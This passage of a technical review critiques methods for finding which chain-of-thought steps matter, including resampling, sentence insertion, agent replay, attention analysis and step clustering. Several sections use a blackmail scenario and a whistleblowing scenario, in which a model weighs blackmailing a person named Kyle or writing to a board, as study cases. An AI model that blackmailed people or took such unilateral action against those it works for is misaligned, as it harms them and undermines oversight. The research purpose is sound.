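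The resilience algorithm can avoid this by resampling from the point where the idea returns instead of discarding the rollout. The careful rollouts would stay in the sample, with only that sentence replaced. If 90% of them still succeeded, the overall rate would remain 55% and the measured effect would be zero.

However, the published procedure only partly achieves this. The pseudocode moves the cut to the closest match, which may not be the first one. If the idea returns at sentence 20 and again, in wording closer to the original, at sentence 35, the algorithm resamples from sentence 35 and leaves sentence 20 in place. The importance formula requires that no later sentence matches, so it would exclude this rollout. It would also exclude any rollout that still contained the idea after the maximum number of rounds, and these exclusions bring back some of the selection problem.

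Anyone using the method can reduce the bias by always cutting at the first match and taking exactly one final trace from each starting rollout. They should also report the share of rollouts that reach the maximum number of rounds. A large difference in success rate between rollouts that never restated the idea and those that needed several rounds suggests that simple filtering would have given a misleading result.

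Even with these changes, the results for very persistent ideas need careful interpretation. If the model restates an idea in 99 of 100 continuations, the remaining one may contain strange reasoning, and its outcome may be weak evidence of how the model usually works.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

Researchers can also insert a sentence and see whether the model behaves differently. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour by introducing an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question.

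The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they sampled a batch of possible next sentences from the model and used embeddings to select those with the intended meaning. They made the edits at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace.

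Off-policy edits had almost no effect on the blackmail and whistleblowing rates. On-policy edits had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets, though the typical effect was smaller. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The researchers also compared the text just before and after each insertion to judge whether the model had ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it without changing direction, or changed its plan.

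| Inserted sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled on-policy | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
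| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |

In the blackmail scenario, plan changes were only about 3 to 5 percentage points more common after resampled sentences than after off-policy ones. There was a larger difference in how often the model ignored the sentence. It ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones, usually acknowledging them instead. Off-policy edits therefore seem to change the model's plan briefly about as often as resampled ones do, but the change rarely lasts until the final decision.

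These local labels are also quite noisy. They cover only 128 characters on each side of the insertion, and models often change topic unprompted. In one of the paper's examples, the model has been considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." Two continuations both drop the idea, but the one that turns to another email is labelled "no effect" and the one that considers writing to the board is labelled "plan shift". Labelling traces with no insertion would show how often the plan changes without one.

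### The mathematics results

The advantage of on-policy edits was less clear on MATH problems. The table includes the average size of the local effect, scored from 0 to 5, with its standard error.

| Inserted sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% | 3.59 ± 0.02 |
| Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 ± 0.02 |
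| Same model, other context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 3.54 ± 0.02 |
| Resampled on-policy | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% | 3.84 ± 0.06 |

Here the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, the reverse of the blackmail result. Yet resampled sentences had the highest average score and handwritten ones the lowest, so which edit works better depends on the local measure used. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes to a strategy do. It is too early to assume that off-policy edits always understate a step's effect.

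### Why a model may reject edited text

In their slides, Macar and colleagues propose that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model treats an inserted sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". They also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it construct sentences. These were still less effective than resampled ones, so using probable tokens is apparently not enough.

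Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They had gpt-oss-20b add two three-digit numbers in stages and changed a digit in the working, for example from 511 to 611. When they let the model continue, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled traces and carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In the remaining traces, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the mistake, sometimes by inventing an unnecessary step that made the wrong number fit.

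Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit changes how the model uses its working. Attention controls which earlier tokens the model draws information from. At the second addition, the model's next result followed from the altered number in 21.1% of cases. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited sums, the share rose to 73.3%. Attention patterns from other edited sums gave only 14.7%, so fixing the pattern was not enough to cause the rise.

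They conclude that a step may be part of the real computation in an ordinary trace but lose that role once a researcher edits it. If so, a test that edits the step would wrongly class it as unimportant. However, the forced attention may also have stopped the model from checking the altered number against the rest of the sum, so the 73.3% is not a clean estimate of how much the model normally relies on its working.

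It is also uncertain how far this explains the blackmail results. A wrong sum is easy to detect, and the model can probably do three-digit addition without writing out the steps. But "But is that ethical?" contains no error to correct, and a model may ignore it simply because it is too vague to bear on the plan.

### What else a resampled sentence contains

Resampled sentences may work better than handwritten ones partly because they contain more information. Suppose a researcher wants to test the effect of doubt in the coat problem. The handwritten edit is "I'm not sure about this." The model's resampled sentence is "Wait, I'm not sure, because the price was already 100 when the cut came." Both express doubt, and an embedding filter could accept both, but the second also contains the fact that solves the problem. If it raises the success rate, the researcher may wrongly attribute the fact's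 effect to doubt.

The same can happen in the blackmail scenario, where a sampled sentence may both raise an ethical concern and propose writing to the board. The same-model condition controls for writing style, but a sentence from another context isn't connected to the current plan, so it differs from the resampled sentence in both content and naturalness.

For a fairer comparison, the researcher could write a sentence that expresses the same doubt and states the same fact as the resampled one, and insert it at the same position. The researcher could also test several resampled sentences that share the target meaning but differ in other details. If only those that mention the board reduce blackmail, the alternative plan matters more than the ethical concern.

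On-policy edits are also possible only where the model sometimes writes a suitable sentence. If none of 1,000 samples expresses doubt at some position, the researcher can't measure the effect of doubt there without an off-policy edit. Averages for on-policy and off-policy edits are comparable only if they cover the same positions.

### Resampling an agent's actions

When an agent uses tools, the prefix includes the state of its environment as well as the text. If a coding agent deletes a file in step 10, the researcher has to restore the file before resampling from step 9. Otherwise, the agent's history won't match its environment.

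In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the recorded commands of an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects, using a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software and files). After each step they compared the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring details such as timestamps. They dropped a transcript if any step failed to match, and reconstructed 70 of 94. They also saved copies of the container at regular intervals so that later rollouts didn't have to repeat the whole run.

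They then let the agent continue from each restored state with its remaining budget of steps and measured how often it succeeded. They first ran eight rollouts from each saved point, then added more wherever neighbouring success rates differed by at least 0.25. This took 15,576 rollouts for 47 failed runs by a Qwen agent, or about 331 per run. Finding prompts with variable outcomes was again a constraint, as only 21 of 150 tasks had between two and six successes in eight attempts.

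The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and name the first mistake. At 64 of the 95 labelled steps they tested, the measured success rate didn't fall. But with 16 rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18 when success rates are near 50%. A true fall of 0.1 would be measured as no fall or a rise almost 30% of the time, so some of these labels may mark small but real mistakes.

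The measured values were still more useful than the judges' labels for choosing where to restart failed runs. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at points chosen from the values would raise the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the labeled points gave no improvement. The Qwen agent ran with its long reasoning switched off, so these results show which actions were decisive but not which thoughts led to them.

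Another risk is to credit a correction with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, handle this with a placebo. They restore the state before a chosen action, replace that action and let the agent continue five times. They also replay the original action from the same state and let the agent continue another five times. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

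If the agent succeeds in four of five rollouts after the correction and one of five after its own action, the causal repair is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, the correction would appear responsible for all four successes.

The study uses a simulated back office for an online shop, where the same actions always produce the same results. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one corrected action per run. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but no difference between two models was statistically reliable after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

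These corrections had large effects even though they were off-policy, meaning that a different model wrote them. This is probably because a new action changes the environment or returns new information, which is harder for the agent to disregard than an inserted thought. The researchers also selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself, which left plenty of room for improvement. Canale and Soulis discard any free text in the corrected action before running it, so that the other model can't give the agent a written plan. This deals with the extra-content problem that affects resampled sentences.

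Dropping transcripts that can't be replayed may bias results towards simple, predictable environments. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which resumes computer-use agents from earlier states, also drops cases where replay fails, leaving 83 cases. Saving the state while the agent runs is easier. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) does this, so all branches start from the same saved session.

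Transcripts from real users often have no saved state. *Trace2Eval* (2026) has an AI agent infer the original files and settings from the recorded tool results. It then replays the tool calls and checks whether they produce the same results. A perfect match confirms only the parts of the environment that the original run touched. If a new rollout opens a file that the original agent never read, that file may be missing or wrong, and the rollout may fail for a reason unrelated to the step under test.

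## Tracing which steps feed which later steps

Counterfactual importance shows whether a step changes the answer, but not how. The step might supply a number for the next calculation, or it might prompt a check forty sentences later. To find out, researchers estimate how strongly each step affects each later one and collect the estimates in a matrix.

### Which later sentences become more likely

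Bogdan and colleagues reuse the rollouts they drew for counterfactual importance. They count how often a later sentence appears in them with and without the earlier one. For an earlier sentence A and a later sentence B:

importance(A → B) = P(B appears, if A stays) − P(B appears, if the model writes something different in place of A)

B counts as appearing if some sentence in the rollout has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to B. A positive value means that A makes B more likely, and a negative value means less likely.

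In one incorrect trace, the model has to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers 1 to 488. The right answer is 90, but the model gets 89 because it counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12: plans to count the 4s in the units place | 16: "Starting with the 4's." | +0.39 |
| 39: adds up the 4s to get 187 | 83: decides to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place | −0.22 |
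| 63: works out the difference, 187 − 98 = 89 | 64: "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." | +0.24 |
| 64: doubts the difference | 65: decides to go through each step again | +0.32 |
| 83: decides to recheck the hundreds place | 86: confirms it and moves on to the tens place | +0.43 |

The model's doubt in sentence 64 also made four later checking sentences more likely, each by about 0.25. Two of these, sentences 83 and 86, check the hundreds and tens places, while the mistake was in the units place.

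Small entries in such a matrix are unreliable. With 100 rollouts in each of the two conditions being compared, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.07, and the smallest link that Bogdan and colleagues list is 0.06. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 515 false links even if no sentence affected any other.

Rollout length can create false links too. A sentence that prompts more checking makes the rollout longer, so every later sentence is more likely to have a match in it. Reimplementing the method from the paper's pseudocode would also give smaller measured effects, because the pseudocode leaves out the filter that removes replacements with the same meaning as A.

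### Direct and total effects

Resampling measures a total effect, which includes everything that happens between the two steps. Take three steps from the coat problem:

- A: "The cut applies to the raised price."
- B: "A quarter of 100 is 25."
- C: "So the coat costs 75 euros."

Suppose the model writes B 90% of the time after A and 40% of the time after a different sentence. It writes C 95% of the time after B and 15% of the time without B, whether or not A is there. The total effect of A on C is then

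(0.90 − 0.40) × (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.40

The direct effect of A on C is the effect that remains when the steps between them stay the same. Here it is zero, because once B is in the text, the model writes C 95% of the time with or without A.

The total effect shows whether C would have appeared if the model had taken another route at A. The direct effect is more useful for finding which earlier steps the model draws on as it writes C. Resampling can't isolate the direct effect, because the model rewrites everything after the cut. Researchers can instead examine or alter how the model processes a finished trace, whose wording stays fixed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly separates the direct effect of a hint in the prompt on the answer from the effect that passes through the chain of thought.

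### Receiver heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every token, each head divides a total attention weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, and one forward pass over a trace computes all of these weights.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few sentences:

1. For each head, they averaged the weights between the tokens of every two sentences, which gives a sentence-by-sentence matrix.
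2. For each sentence, they averaged the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones so that only sentences at least four apart count.
3. For each head, they calculated the kurtosis of these sentence scores, then averaged it over the 20 traces.

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = the average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

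Here x is a sentence's score, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. If a head gives one sentence in 20 a high score and the other 19 the same low score, the kurtosis is about 18. If ten sentences have the high score and ten the low one, it is 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some software subtracts this 3 from the kurtosis it reports. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the total amount of attention, so a head can have high kurtosis even if its scores are all small.

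The researchers call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. They calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. A head that concentrates its attention on a few sentences in some problems therefore tends to do so in others.

Receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation between the sentence scores of two heads was 0.60 among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis. But it was 0.45 among randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

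These heads attended most to plans, uncertainty management and self-checking, and very little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for plans and uncertainty management, but not for self-checking, which had low counterfactual importance.

Bogdan and colleagues counted 16 heads as receivers when comparing categories, 32 in their case study and 64 when comparing attention with resampling. They also used 64 for their second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because the differences between categories were more pronounced. A new study should choose the number in advance or report results for several.

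### Do receiver heads matter for reasoning?

To test whether the model depends on its receiver heads, the researchers switched them off and had it attempt 32 problems 16 times each. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model answered correctly 64.1% of the time.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
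|---|---|---|
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27% of all heads) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 heads switched off, the gap between the two conditions was significant (p = 0.02). This is fairly weak evidence that receiver heads have a special role, because removing any quarter of the heads does great damage, and the choice of receiver heads accounts for only about 10 of the 36 percentage points lost.

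The comparison with a base model, one without reasoning training, is also inconclusive. When Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference for the Llama model and call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The reasoning model had also written the traces, while the base model might never have produced them. Running both models on text that neither wrote would help separate the effects of training and familiarity.

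### What attention scores can't show

A high attention weight shows that a head moved information from a sentence, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it. Two sentences can receive equal attention even if only one affects the output. The correlation with resampling mentioned earlier was weak (0.22) but positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

A sentence's score also depends on its position in the trace, and Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects. A later sentence shares the same total weight with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score. But the sentences that follow it are closer on average, which raises its score because heads attend more to nearby text. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel. The researchers report that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, but their only correction for it was to leave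 out nearby pairs.

Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of distance more directly in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*. They inserted blank filler between key insights and the final answer in traces on 60 competition problems. With 40% more distance, the raw attention score from the answer to an insight fell by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in the last suitable layer of Gemma-4-31B. The insight and everything before it were unchanged, so distance was the main cause.

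The percentages are hard to interpret because a head's weights depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Adding the same number to every score would change the percentage but not the weights. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

In their third method, Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the finished trace again, but block all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens in each later sentence. A high average means that the model relied on the blocked sentence when it predicted the later one.

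This takes one forward pass for each blocked sentence, plus one with nothing blocked. A 144-sentence trace takes 145 passes without generating new text, compared with 14,400 rollouts for resampling.

The researchers intend the method to measure direct effects, since the wording between the two sentences stays fixed. But the block changes the model's activations at every sentence in between. In the coat example, the activations at step B may carry information from A that the words of B don't express, and blocking A removes this information from both B and C. The measured effect on C therefore includes any effect A has through B's activations. To isolate A's direct effect on C, a researcher could block only the attention from C's tokens to A.

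*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also intervenes on steps one at a time, in models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. It likewise finds that influence doesn't simply pass from each step to the next.

### How well suppression agrees with resampling

Bogdan and colleagues compared the suppression matrix with the resampling matrix for each trace. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces and averaged 0.20. It averaged 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart, where direct effects probably make up more of the total.

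Both figures indicate weak agreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.20 means that the two methods agree on which of two randomly chosen links is stronger about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.34, they agree about 62% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial given that the methods measure different kinds of effect and resampling is noisy. Those are fair reasons not to expect a high correlation, but the correlations are still too low to confirm any individual link.

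The distance between sentences may also explain some of the agreement. If both methods tend to give higher scores to nearby sentences, their matrices will correlate even if the scores are otherwise unrelated. The higher correlation for close pairs doesn't rule this out, since influence may fall most steeply over the first few sentences. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs exactly one, two or three sentences apart would remove the effect of distance.

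In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report an independent test in which the distance between steps matters a great deal. They used language models to mark which steps in a trace build on which earlier ones, then tried to predict these links from suppression scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. They also checked 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that the annotation had left unlinked. In 76.7% of these pairs, the two steps were unconnected or only distantly connected, and the rest were annotation errors.

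Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependence inside the model doesn't follow the structure of the text. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the nearest steps because the prompt told the annotating language model that sources are usually close by. The annotated links also record what a reader would say a step builds on, and the reasoning model may use something else. So this test can't show whether the low agreement means that suppression is inaccurate or that the text is a poor guide to the computation.

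### A dependency map of the hexadecimal problem

Bogdan and colleagues used suppression to map the trace about the number of bits in 66666₁₆. In that trace, the model first proposes 20, then converts to decimal and finds the right answer, 19. They picked out five links at local peaks in the matrix.

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 → 43 | Decides to check the 20-bit answer and mentions leading zeros | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
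| 43 → 65 | States the 19-bit result | "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 12 → 66 | Decides to check the 20-bit answer and mentions leading zeros | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
| 32 → 46 | Finishes the decimal value, 419,430 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 32 → 59 | Finishes the decimal value, 419,430 | "That seems correct." |

The first three links connect the proposal to the discrepancy and then to its resolution. The other two connect a calculation to the decision to recheck it and to the confirmation that it was right.

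Sentence 12 had looked unhelpful when the final answer was resampled, but according to the map, it later contributed to the model's explanation of why 20 was wrong. That explanation didn't immediately settle which answer was correct, and the question was still open in sentence 71.

The map is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 74 sentences before the model converged form 2,701 pairs, and Bogdan and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as a link. Their list also links neither sentence 8 nor sentence 11 to sentence 42, although both state the answer of 20 bits that the model recalls there. This may be because blocking either sentence leaves the other available. Methods that remove one step at a time will generally miss information that the trace contains twice.

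Resampling could test the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66. If the leading-zeros explanation appears much less often when the model writes something else at sentence 12, then sentence 12 contributes to that explanation. This test would need only the rollouts that Bogdan and Macar have published.

### AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method called AttriCoT. It divides the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units, mostly at blank lines. It then deletes one unit, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the probability the model assigns to each later unit.

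The attribution is local, meaning it explains why the model wrote the particular words in this trace. Bogdan and colleagues' KL divergence covers the model's whole set of predictions, including words it didn't write. If a deletion shifts probability only between words the model didn't write, the KL divergence rises but AttriCoT's score stays at zero, just as advantage doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another.

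Wei and colleagues describe the trace with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on the ones before it. For a unit t, the equation is

s(t) = c(t) + the sum, over all earlier units i, of b(i, t) × present(i) + error

Here s(t) is the average log probability of unit t's tokens, c(t) is a constant, and present(i) is 1 if unit i is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient b(i, t) is the importance of unit i for unit t, and linear regression estimates it from the deletions. If deleting the remark about the raised price lowers the average log probability of a later step from −0.10 to −0.50, the coefficient is 0.40, and the typical probability of a token in that step falls from about 90% to 61%.

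By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once and applies no penalty to the regression coefficients, so each coefficient equals the drop in log probability when that unit is missing. The regression therefore gives the same result as ordinary leave-one-out analysis, with a different outcome measure from Bogdan and colleagues' version.

The regression only matters in a second version, AttriCoT-2x, which also deletes pairs of units. Suppose a trace states a result twice. Deleting either statement alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers a later unit's log probability by 2. Leave-one-out gives both statements a coefficient of zero. A regression on all four combinations of keeping and deleting them gives each a coefficient of 1, which at least shows that they matter. But AttriCoT-2x tests only as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, that is 100 of 4,950 pairs, so it will miss most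 duplicates. This may be why it scored only slightly higher than the default in most of the tests.

### Testing the attributions

Wei and colleagues tested the methods on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. A larger area under the resulting curve means that deleting the method's top-ranked units lowered the log probability more.

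AttriCoT beat the KL method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its area was 3–21% larger on four of the datasets. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, its lead was at most 4%, and the KL method was narrowly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

The test favours AttriCoT, because it measures the same drop in log probability that AttriCoT uses to rank units. If a researcher deletes only the top-ranked unit, AttriCoT's choice is the best possible by construction. Its lead therefore doesn't show that its links are more accurate, and the KL method's score was notably close despite this disadvantage.

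The comparison does help in choosing a version of the KL method. Bogdan and colleagues' paper specifies a logarithm, but Wei and colleagues found that the published code omits it, and on GSM8K the version without it did better for all four models. The choice can change a ranking considerably. Two tokens with divergences of 0.0001 and 1 have the same average logarithm as two tokens at 0.01, but their plain average is about 50 times as high.

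The other methods did much worse than AttriCoT. On GSM8K, language models read the trace and ranked the earlier units, but the best of these rankings reached only 43–71% of AttriCoT's area. Dependence between steps, like the importance of single steps, is therefore hard to judge from the text. A method that used less compute, removing a unit's attention weights in just one layer, reached 35–51%.

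### Gaps in the text

Both attention suppression and deletion put the model in conditions that were rare or absent in training. After a deletion, a step that begins with "So" may follow an unrelated sentence. The next words then become less probable partly because the text no longer reads naturally, even if the deleted step contained no information needed to predict them. This would inflate the scores of neighbouring steps in particular. In AttriCoT's results, importance falls steeply over the first few steps of distance and then levels off, but real dependence on recent steps would produce the same pattern.

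One way to estimate the size of this problem is to replace the step with a harmless one that fits the surrounding text, such as a restatement of the question, and compare the effect with that of simply deleting the step. If the two effects are similar, they are probably due more to the missing content than to the gap.

Averages over many traces are less sensitive to errors in single links. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt's importance relative to earlier steps was high at the start of the output, fell, and then rose to a peak, usually 50% to 80% of the way through. The peak came later on harder problems. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the question to check an answer it has just reached, but they haven't yet tested this. Labelling the steps around the peak would show whether they are checks.

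## Grouping many traces to find recurring steps and strategies

A dependency map covers one trace. Another trace from the same prompt contains different sentences in a different order, so the two maps can't be lined up directly. To learn what a model usually does on a prompt, researchers have to decide which steps in different traces count as the same. They can match single steps ("80 × 1.25 = 100") or whole strategies ("work out the two prices one after the other").

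### Clustering steps by meaning

Semantic step clustering compresses many traces from one prompt into a graph. Its developers sample 1,000 traces from the same model, then do the following:

1. Divide each trace into chunks, such as a new fact, one algebraic operation, a check or a provisional answer, using hand-written rules.
2. Turn each chunk into a vector with a sentence-embedding network and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
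3. Put each chunk in its own cluster, then keep merging the two most similar clusters until no two have a similarity of at least 0.75.
4. Find clusters that are still separate but have an average similarity above 0.75. Show a few sentences from each to GPT-4o mini and ask whether they belong together.
5. Link every two clusters that the model would merge, then apply the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely linked groups in a network. Merge a group if it contains at least half of all possible links between its members.

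In step 3, the similarity of two clusters is that of their worst-matching pair:

similarity(A, B) = the lowest cos(u, v) for any chunk u in A and any chunk v in B

The developers tuned both thresholds by hand. When they later tested the graph, whole sentences worked about as well as chunks, so a new study could skip the chunking rules.

### Semantic drift

The worst-pair rule fixes a problem in the first version of the method, which merged any chunks with a high enough similarity and then any clusters that GPT-4o mini considered equivalent. Some clusters ended up containing completely unrelated steps, because a chain of similar pairs can connect two sentences that have little in common. Take three sentences about the 80-euro coat, with invented similarities:

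- A: "80 × 1.25 = 100."
- B: "So the price is now 100."
- C: "The cut applies to the price of 100."

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.85, B and C 0.80, and A and C 0.55. The first version would put all three in one cluster. Under the worst-pair rule, A and B merge, but C stays out because its similarity to A is only 0.55.

The Leiden step similarly stops a few generous judgements by GPT-4o mini from joining many clusters. The developers found that requiring every pair in a group to match was too strict, but their rule still allows some drift. In a chain of n clusters, where each matches only its neighbours, n − 1 of the n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs are linked, a share of 2 ÷ n. A chain of four just qualifies, with half its pairs linked, but longer chains don't. Reading the least similar members of each large cluster is a quick check for this drift.

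Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, use a looser rule to combine 12 traces, three from each of four models. They merge clusters with a mean similarity of at least 0.55, which would put all three coat sentences together, and then have a language model check the result. Without this check, the accuracy of the answers they derived from the graph fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Asking the model about individual pairs of steps made no significant difference to accuracy, but took 1,247 calls per question, compared with about 17 for checking the merged clusters. Human raters agreed with 83% of the merges they reviewed and 98% of the decisions to keep steps apart.

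### Traces as paths through a graph

Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge connects two nodes if one step directly follows the other in some trace. A trace is then a path from the start to an answer. In tests of semantic step clustering on six puzzles, the average trace had 316 tokens and 33 nodes. The graphs averaged about 29 kilobytes, 35 times smaller than the text of the traces.

That is less than one byte for each of the 33,000 steps in 1,000 paths, so the figure probably excludes the full paths, which the developers also needed for their predictions. The traces were short, on average less than a tenth as long as those in *Thought Anchors*, and graphs of longer traces may be much harder to build and read.

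Even the small graphs are hard to read. When the developers drew one from 100 traces of a puzzle about brothers and sisters, they saw no obvious structure. They also read the clusters and found most coherent, with occasional poor ones.

A node for a single step combines traces that may have reached that step in very different ways. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) instead merges two traces at a given point only if their text up to that point is similar enough. Other studies, including *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) and *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cluster a model's internal representations of its steps.

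### Predicting where a prefix leads

A small graph is useful only if it keeps the information that matters. Putting every chunk in one cluster would compress the traces even further but lose that information. The developers therefore tested whether their graph could predict how often the model would answer correctly from a given prefix. They tuned the prediction method on an AIME problem and tested it on six puzzles they had written.

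| Puzzle | Question | Listed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | A vertical cut halves a bagel lying flat on a table. How many holes do the two pieces have? | 0 |
| Starfish | A starfish loses an arm, which grows into a six-pointed star. How many points do the two have, together with a six-pointed star in the sky? | 16 |
| Waffle | How many of seven 3 × 1 × 1 waffles must you eat so that the rest fit in a 2 × 2 × 4 box? | 3 |
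| Well | A cricket can't share a bucket with a beetle, and a snail wants some time in the well without crickets. How few bucket trips rescue most of the three? | 2 |
| Remainder | For how many positive n below 500 does dividing 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ by n + 1 leave a remainder of n? | 379 |
| Chairland | All furniture wears shoes. Mary has enough for herself and her stool. How many more would she need to dress her chair instead? | 0 |

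The traces came from gpt-oss-20b, except those for the bagel puzzle, which was too hard for that model and was given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The listed answer to the remainder puzzle doesn't fit the question as published. The remainder is always either 0 or (n + 1) ÷ 2, so only n = 1 works and the answer should be 1. This may just be a misprint, but anyone repeating the test should check it, because the results depend on which answers count as correct.

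To make a prediction, the developers first give each node a weight based on the share q of traces through it that end correctly:

weight = 1 − H

H is the entropy, in bits, of an outcome that is right with probability q and wrong otherwise. The weight is 1 if all traces through the node end the same way and 0 if half of them are correct. The prediction then takes three steps:

1. Match the chunks of the prefix to clusters, which gives a sequence of L nodes.
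2. Slide a window of L nodes along each of the 1,000 traces. In each window, find the longest series of nodes that also appears in the prefix in the same order, allowing gaps, and add up their weights. The highest total is the trace's score.
3. Take the 20 traces with the highest scores and average their outcomes, weighted by score.

In the first coat example, 20% of traces with the opening remark ("The coat starts at 80 euros") and 90% of those with the remark about the raised price were correct. The remarks have weights of 0.28 and 0.53, respectively. For a prefix with both remarks, a trace that contains both in order scores 0.81, and a trace with only the opening scores 0.28. If the best matches were two correct traces scoring 0.81 each and one incorrect trace scoring 0.28, the predicted success rate would be 1.62 ÷ 1.90, or 85%.

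The opening remark gets a positive weight even though traces without it succeed just as often. Comparing q with the model's overall success rate would avoid giving weight to such uninformative nodes.

### How good the predictions were

For each puzzle, the developers cut about 100 traces at random points and drew 150 rollouts from each prefix. The share of correct rollouts served as the true value, with a standard error of at most 0.04. They measured each method by its root-mean-square error:

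RMSE = √[the average of (predicted share − true share)²]

They compared the graph with five other methods and, for reference, with a constant guess of 50%.

| Prediction method | Average error over the six puzzles |
|---|---|
| Graph | Lowest |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shown the prefix and 20 traces | Similar to the graph |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shown only the prefix | Worse than always guessing 50% |
| Similarity of whole traces, without clusters | Worse than always guessing 50% |
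| Similarity of sentences, without clusters | Worse than always guessing 50% |
| Similarity of chunks, without clusters | Worse than always guessing 50% |

When at least 90% of rollouts from a prefix had the same outcome, the graph did about as well as Gemini with 20 traces, and the three methods without clusters did very badly. When 30–50% of rollouts had the less common outcome, those three methods did best, but they were bound to do well there because they predicted a success rate between 30% and 50% for nearly every prefix.

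Clustering therefore seems to keep information about the outcome, but a constant guess of 50% is a weak baseline. The best constant guess is the average success rate, which anyone with 1,000 traces can calculate. If the true shares average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.3, always guessing 80% instead of 50% lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Without a comparison to this stronger baseline, it is hard to judge how much the graph adds.

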